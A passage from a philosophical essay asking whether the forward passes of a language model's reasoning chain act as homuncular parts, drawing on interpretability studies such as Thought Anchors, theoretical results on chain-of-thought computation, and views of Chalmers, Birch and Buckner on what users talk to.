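Functional analysis offers another way to keep the steps of the chain in the explanation. Cummins explained an ability by dividing it into simpler abilities, and *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2020) argues that such an explanation can be perfectly good without identifying any components. A recipe explains how to make a soufflé whether one cook follows it or five. Similarly, the three steps explain how a chain gets from 17 × 24 to 408. Figdor points out that homuncular functionalism also assigns the simpler abilities to components. The steps therefore give us a correct functional analysis of the chain, but we still don't know which components carry them out.

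### What planning and checking sentences do

Longer chains contain sentences that plan, check and express doubt, and these look more like members of staff. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such sentences have different effects. The study used DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with about 14 billion weights, and ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect chain for each problem. The twenty chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so a sentence took about 29 passes on average.

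A language model sorted the sentences into eight roles. The most common was calculation (32.7%), followed by recalling facts (20.1%), planning (15.5%), and expressing doubt or changing course (14.0%).

To find out how much a sentence mattered, Bogdan and colleagues compared two sets of 100 continuations. In one set, the model continued from just after the sentence. In the other, it continued from just before, so that it wrote a new sentence in that place, and the researchers kept only the cases where the new sentence had a different meaning. They then compared the final answers:

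$$\text{importance}(S_i) = \sum_a p'(a) \log \frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability of final answer $a$ when sentence $S_i$ stays, and $p'(a)$ is its probability when a different sentence takes its place. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with the sentence and 50% of the time without it, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. With natural logarithms, the importance is

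$$0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.22$$

A sentence that made no difference would score 0.

Planning and doubting sentences scored higher than calculations and recalled facts. In an earlier, cruder test, the researchers stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, and calculations changed the answer most. Both results make sense if a plan largely determines the calculations that follow. The model can't answer until it has done the calculation, but it will usually rewrite a calculation that has been removed. An easy problem like 17 × 24 wouldn't show much of this, because most plans for solving it end in 408.

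One of the ten problems asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was on course to answer 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the leading digit needs only three and the answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence, the model began converting the number to decimal instead, and its chance of ending with the right answer rose sharply. It got 419,430, calculated that this has 19 binary digits, noted the conflict with 20, checked both conversions, and finally wrote that leading zeros don't count.

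The researchers also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the predictions in later sentences changed. Sentence 12, where the model decided to recheck the answer of 20, had a strong effect on sentence 43, which noted the conflict, and on sentence 66, which explained it. This looks like a division of labour between a proposer, a checker and someone who settles the matter. But the evidence is limited, because the case study covers one chain, and across all twenty chains the blocking and continuation methods agreed only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.20.

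*Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often bring back an idea a few sentences after researchers have removed it, so a single replacement can make an important idea look dispensable. The paper therefore proposes a stricter measure, which counts only chains of thought where the idea never returns.

The returning ideas suggest that the tendency to check lies in the network rather than in the sentence, since the model will often check at the next opportunity if the sentence is removed. The sentence is more like a note that the checker leaves. Later passes take it as input, but it no more does the checking than a written reminder to count the swabs does the counting.

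Bogdan and colleagues found better candidates inside the network. Each layer has many attention mechanisms, called heads, each with its own weights. Some heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, usually ones that plan, doubt or check. Heads that did so on half of the problems tended to do so on the other half (a correlation of 0.67), and disabling them reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads. These heads do the same narrow job in pass after pass, as a homunculus should. But Bogdan and colleagues warn that a sentence's position in the chain also affects how much attention it gets, so the heads may be picking out sentences partly by position.

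### What writing down a result adds

Passes do explain one ability of the chain, namely carrying out calculations too long for the layers of a single pass. In 2024 Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that if a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision has to answer immediately, it can't solve certain simple problems once the input is long enough, unless it is impractically wide.

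One such problem is deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The task becomes easy if the network can write intermediate results as it goes. For the string 1011, it could write 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means "odd so far" and 0 means "even so far". Each new token depends only on the token before it and the next digit of the string.

The general result has a similar proof. We can build any calculation with yes-or-no values from simple gates, each of which takes one or two earlier values and returns another. An "and" gate, for example, returns yes if both of its inputs are yes. A network can write the value of one gate per token. Each pass finds the gate's inputs among the earlier values and applies the gate, which a fixed number of layers can do however large the calculation is. A chain of $T$ tokens can therefore compute $T$ gates.

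In the grid of layers and columns, what the last layer computes in one column can reach later columns only through the token that the sampler draws. A calculation in a forty-layer network can be at most forty layers deep if all the tokens exist in advance, but it can be 720 layers deep if the network writes eighteen tokens one after another, because it can run through all forty layers eighteen times.

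The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It also shows that a whole can compute things that none of its passes can, which is a difference in kind. Homuncular functionalists look for explanations like this. But a processor running a program for an hour can also compute what it couldn't compute in one cycle. Using a simple device many times is enough to produce such a difference, without further components.

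Tokens can also help without recording any results. Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* discusses an experiment in which Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained models to write rows of dots before answering. On two artificial tasks that the models couldn't solve without dots, they reached between 94% and 100% accuracy with them, probably because each extra token gives the network another column in which to compute. But the dots don't depend on what the network computes, so a program could supply them all in advance and a single pass could fill every column. They therefore allow more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence.

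This is awkward for the reply that the text gives each pass its job. The text before the fifth dot and the text before the sixth differ by only one dot. If the two passes do different work, the difference comes from their positions and from what the network has already computed, and a reader couldn't learn anything about it from the text.

### Is a pass too capable to be a simple part?

The theorem concerns long calculations, and for short ones a pass may be as capable as the chain. Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a single pass, and a model that strong might well give 408 as its first token. If it did, the pass and the chain would have the same job, and dividing the chain into passes would explain nothing about how the model multiplies.

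Even a forward pass that leads only to a comma runs the same network that can multiply numbers. This needn't matter by itself, because a job can be simple even if the worker who does it is clever. If a professor of accounting waters the plants, we can explain how the plants get watered without mentioning accounting.

The harder problem is that no one gives the pass its instructions. In the invented program, an overseer called on the reader, the rememberer and the evaluator in the right order. The loop has no overseer, since the program that runs the model only appends tokens. At each step the network has to determine from the text whether to multiply, add or write a comma, and then do it. Every pass therefore does the overseer's job as well as carrying out the current step, and the overseer's job is hardly simpler than the chain's, because the overseer has to understand the whole problem.

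Since Figdor rejects the rule that parts must be simpler than the whole, and Sober allows that a mind may contain other minds, a pass's cleverness doesn't prove that it isn't a part. But if we explain how a model understands a question or knows its multiplication tables by appealing to its passes, we then have to explain the same abilities in the pass. We make progress only when we reach heads, circuits and patterns of activity, and we could have started with those.

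### One system that changes

Perhaps we should take a third view, on which a reasoning chain is the activity of one system and the passes are successive moments in it, not parts that combine. Strictly speaking, the cache and the text are the system's states, and a pass is the change from one state to the next.

Both of the other models explain a whole by parts that work together. A committee's procedure combines its members' judgments, and the evaluator's comparers pass results to one another. On the third view, neither model applies to the passes, because only one thing is at work. If a woman starts a crossword on Monday and finishes it on Tuesday, we don't say that two people cooperated. Some philosophers think a person has temporal parts, such as a Monday part and a Tuesday part, but even they don't say that these parts cooperate.

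The view depends on how strong the links between the successive states are, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks they are too weak. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he argues that one pass is connected to the next only by the transcript and by the similarity of the weights. On one common theory, a human being is the same person over time because memories, beliefs and desires last from one moment to the next. Birch finds nothing like this in a chatbot, so he considers the character that people seem to talk to an illusion.

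Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention connects the passes much more closely. They calculate that in Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate streams of information from earlier positions (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each a list of 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles an intention, such as the plan for "rabbit" that Lindsey and colleagues found.

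They illustrate the difference between these streams and the transcript by imagining that the service switches to another model after the words "His hunger". The new model can't use the old cache, because keys and values work only with the weights that produced them. It has to process the text again and may plan a different ending, such as "grew into a lifelong habit". In the multiplication, a switch after "17 × 20 = 340," would do less harm, since another model could easily infer from the text that it should multiply by 4 next.

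But companies also move conversations between computers that run the same model, and usually rebuild the cache from the text instead of sending it. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this recreates almost exactly the same states, including the plan for "rabbit". Birch could reply that if the text and the weights are enough to rebuild everything that attention carries, perhaps they are the whole connection. Beckmann and Butlin allow either that a new individual begins on each computer or that one individual continues after an interruption.

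The two sides disagree about whether an accurate copy of a state is as good as the state itself, an old problem about persons and teleporters. The explanation of how the model gets 408 doesn't depend on the answer. Whether the program keeps the cache or rebuilds it, attention retrieves the same value for "340", to within rounding, and the later computations depend on the earlier ones in the same order.

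### Chalmers's threads

A conversation with a language model may last for hours and run on many computers, sometimes with several models. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that the user is talking to a "quasi-agent", which has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it, whether or not the system has real beliefs. Chalmers admits that this condition is easy to meet, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has some quasi-beliefs.

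He identifies the quasi-agent with a thread, a series of stages in which each one inherits the conversation so far from the one before. The inherited text works roughly like memory. He denies that the quasi-agent is the model, partly because the model is abstract and doesn't change during a conversation. He also denies that it is a piece of hardware, since one conversation may use several computers and one computer may serve many conversations.

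Each of Chalmers's stages covers a whole turn of the conversation, which may take thousands of passes. The evidence that a thread quasi-believes a user is allergic to nuts is its behavior over many turns. On this account, no single pass needs to quasi-believe or quasi-want anything. A thread therefore resembles one person with a memory more than a club with members, so Chalmers's account fits the third view well.

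This description fits less well when the models change. Chalmers says that the thread continues, while Beckmann and Butlin think that one mind ends and another begins, because the new model replaces all the states that resembled beliefs and intentions. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further than Chalmers, arguing that the character in a conversation doesn't belong to any particular model and that the user helps one or more models to sustain it. If so, the system that changes from state to state includes a person, who is certainly an agent. The system would then have some of the features of a group, but its members would be the user and the models, not the passes.

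### A language model as inner speech

Buckner asks instead what a language model could be a part of. He thinks "pure" models, trained only to predict text, aren't agents because they lack lasting memories of their own, consistent long-term goals, and a way to keep a complicated plan on track. He calls them "agent smoothies" because their training data comes from millions of people. He adds that the description may not fit newer systems, because companies have added some of the missing abilities to them.

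He proposes that a language model could do for a larger system what inner speech does for a person. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky observed that young children talk themselves through difficult tasks, such as tying their shoes, and argued that this speech later becomes silent. Inner speech helps people remember a sequence of actions, direct their attention and combine information from different sources. A model that produces one token at a time would be slow and serial, much like inner speech.

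Google's Inner Monologue robot already works somewhat like this. One component describes the scene in words, another reports whether an action succeeded, and a language model reads both and plans the next action. When told to put coloured blocks into bowls of a different colour, the system lists which block should go where, then moves them one at a time. When a block was too heavy to lift, the language model proposed finding a lighter one.

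These components are much better homunculi than forward passes. Each has a narrower job than the robot, they work alongside one another, and an engineer could replace the scene describer without changing the planner. The language model is the cleverest component, but it is still only one of several. For the robot, the model's forward passes are like the successive words of a sentence that a person says silently.

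One network can also fill several roles, like the shopkeeper who is both cashier and bookkeeper. Voyager, a program that plays the computer game Minecraft, makes separate calls to GPT-4 to plan actions and to check whether they succeeded. The planner and the checker run the same weights, yet each has a standing job because the program uses each kind of call for a different purpose. But each role here takes a whole answer, produced by hundreds of passes or more, and the surrounding program divides the jobs.

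Buckner doesn't claim that inner speech is the only way to reason. People who report almost no inner speech do worse on tests of rhyming and verbal memory, but about as well as others at switching between tasks. Someone with no inner voice might work out 17 × 24 by picturing a rectangle 24 units long and 17 wide and cutting it into pieces 20 and 4 units long.
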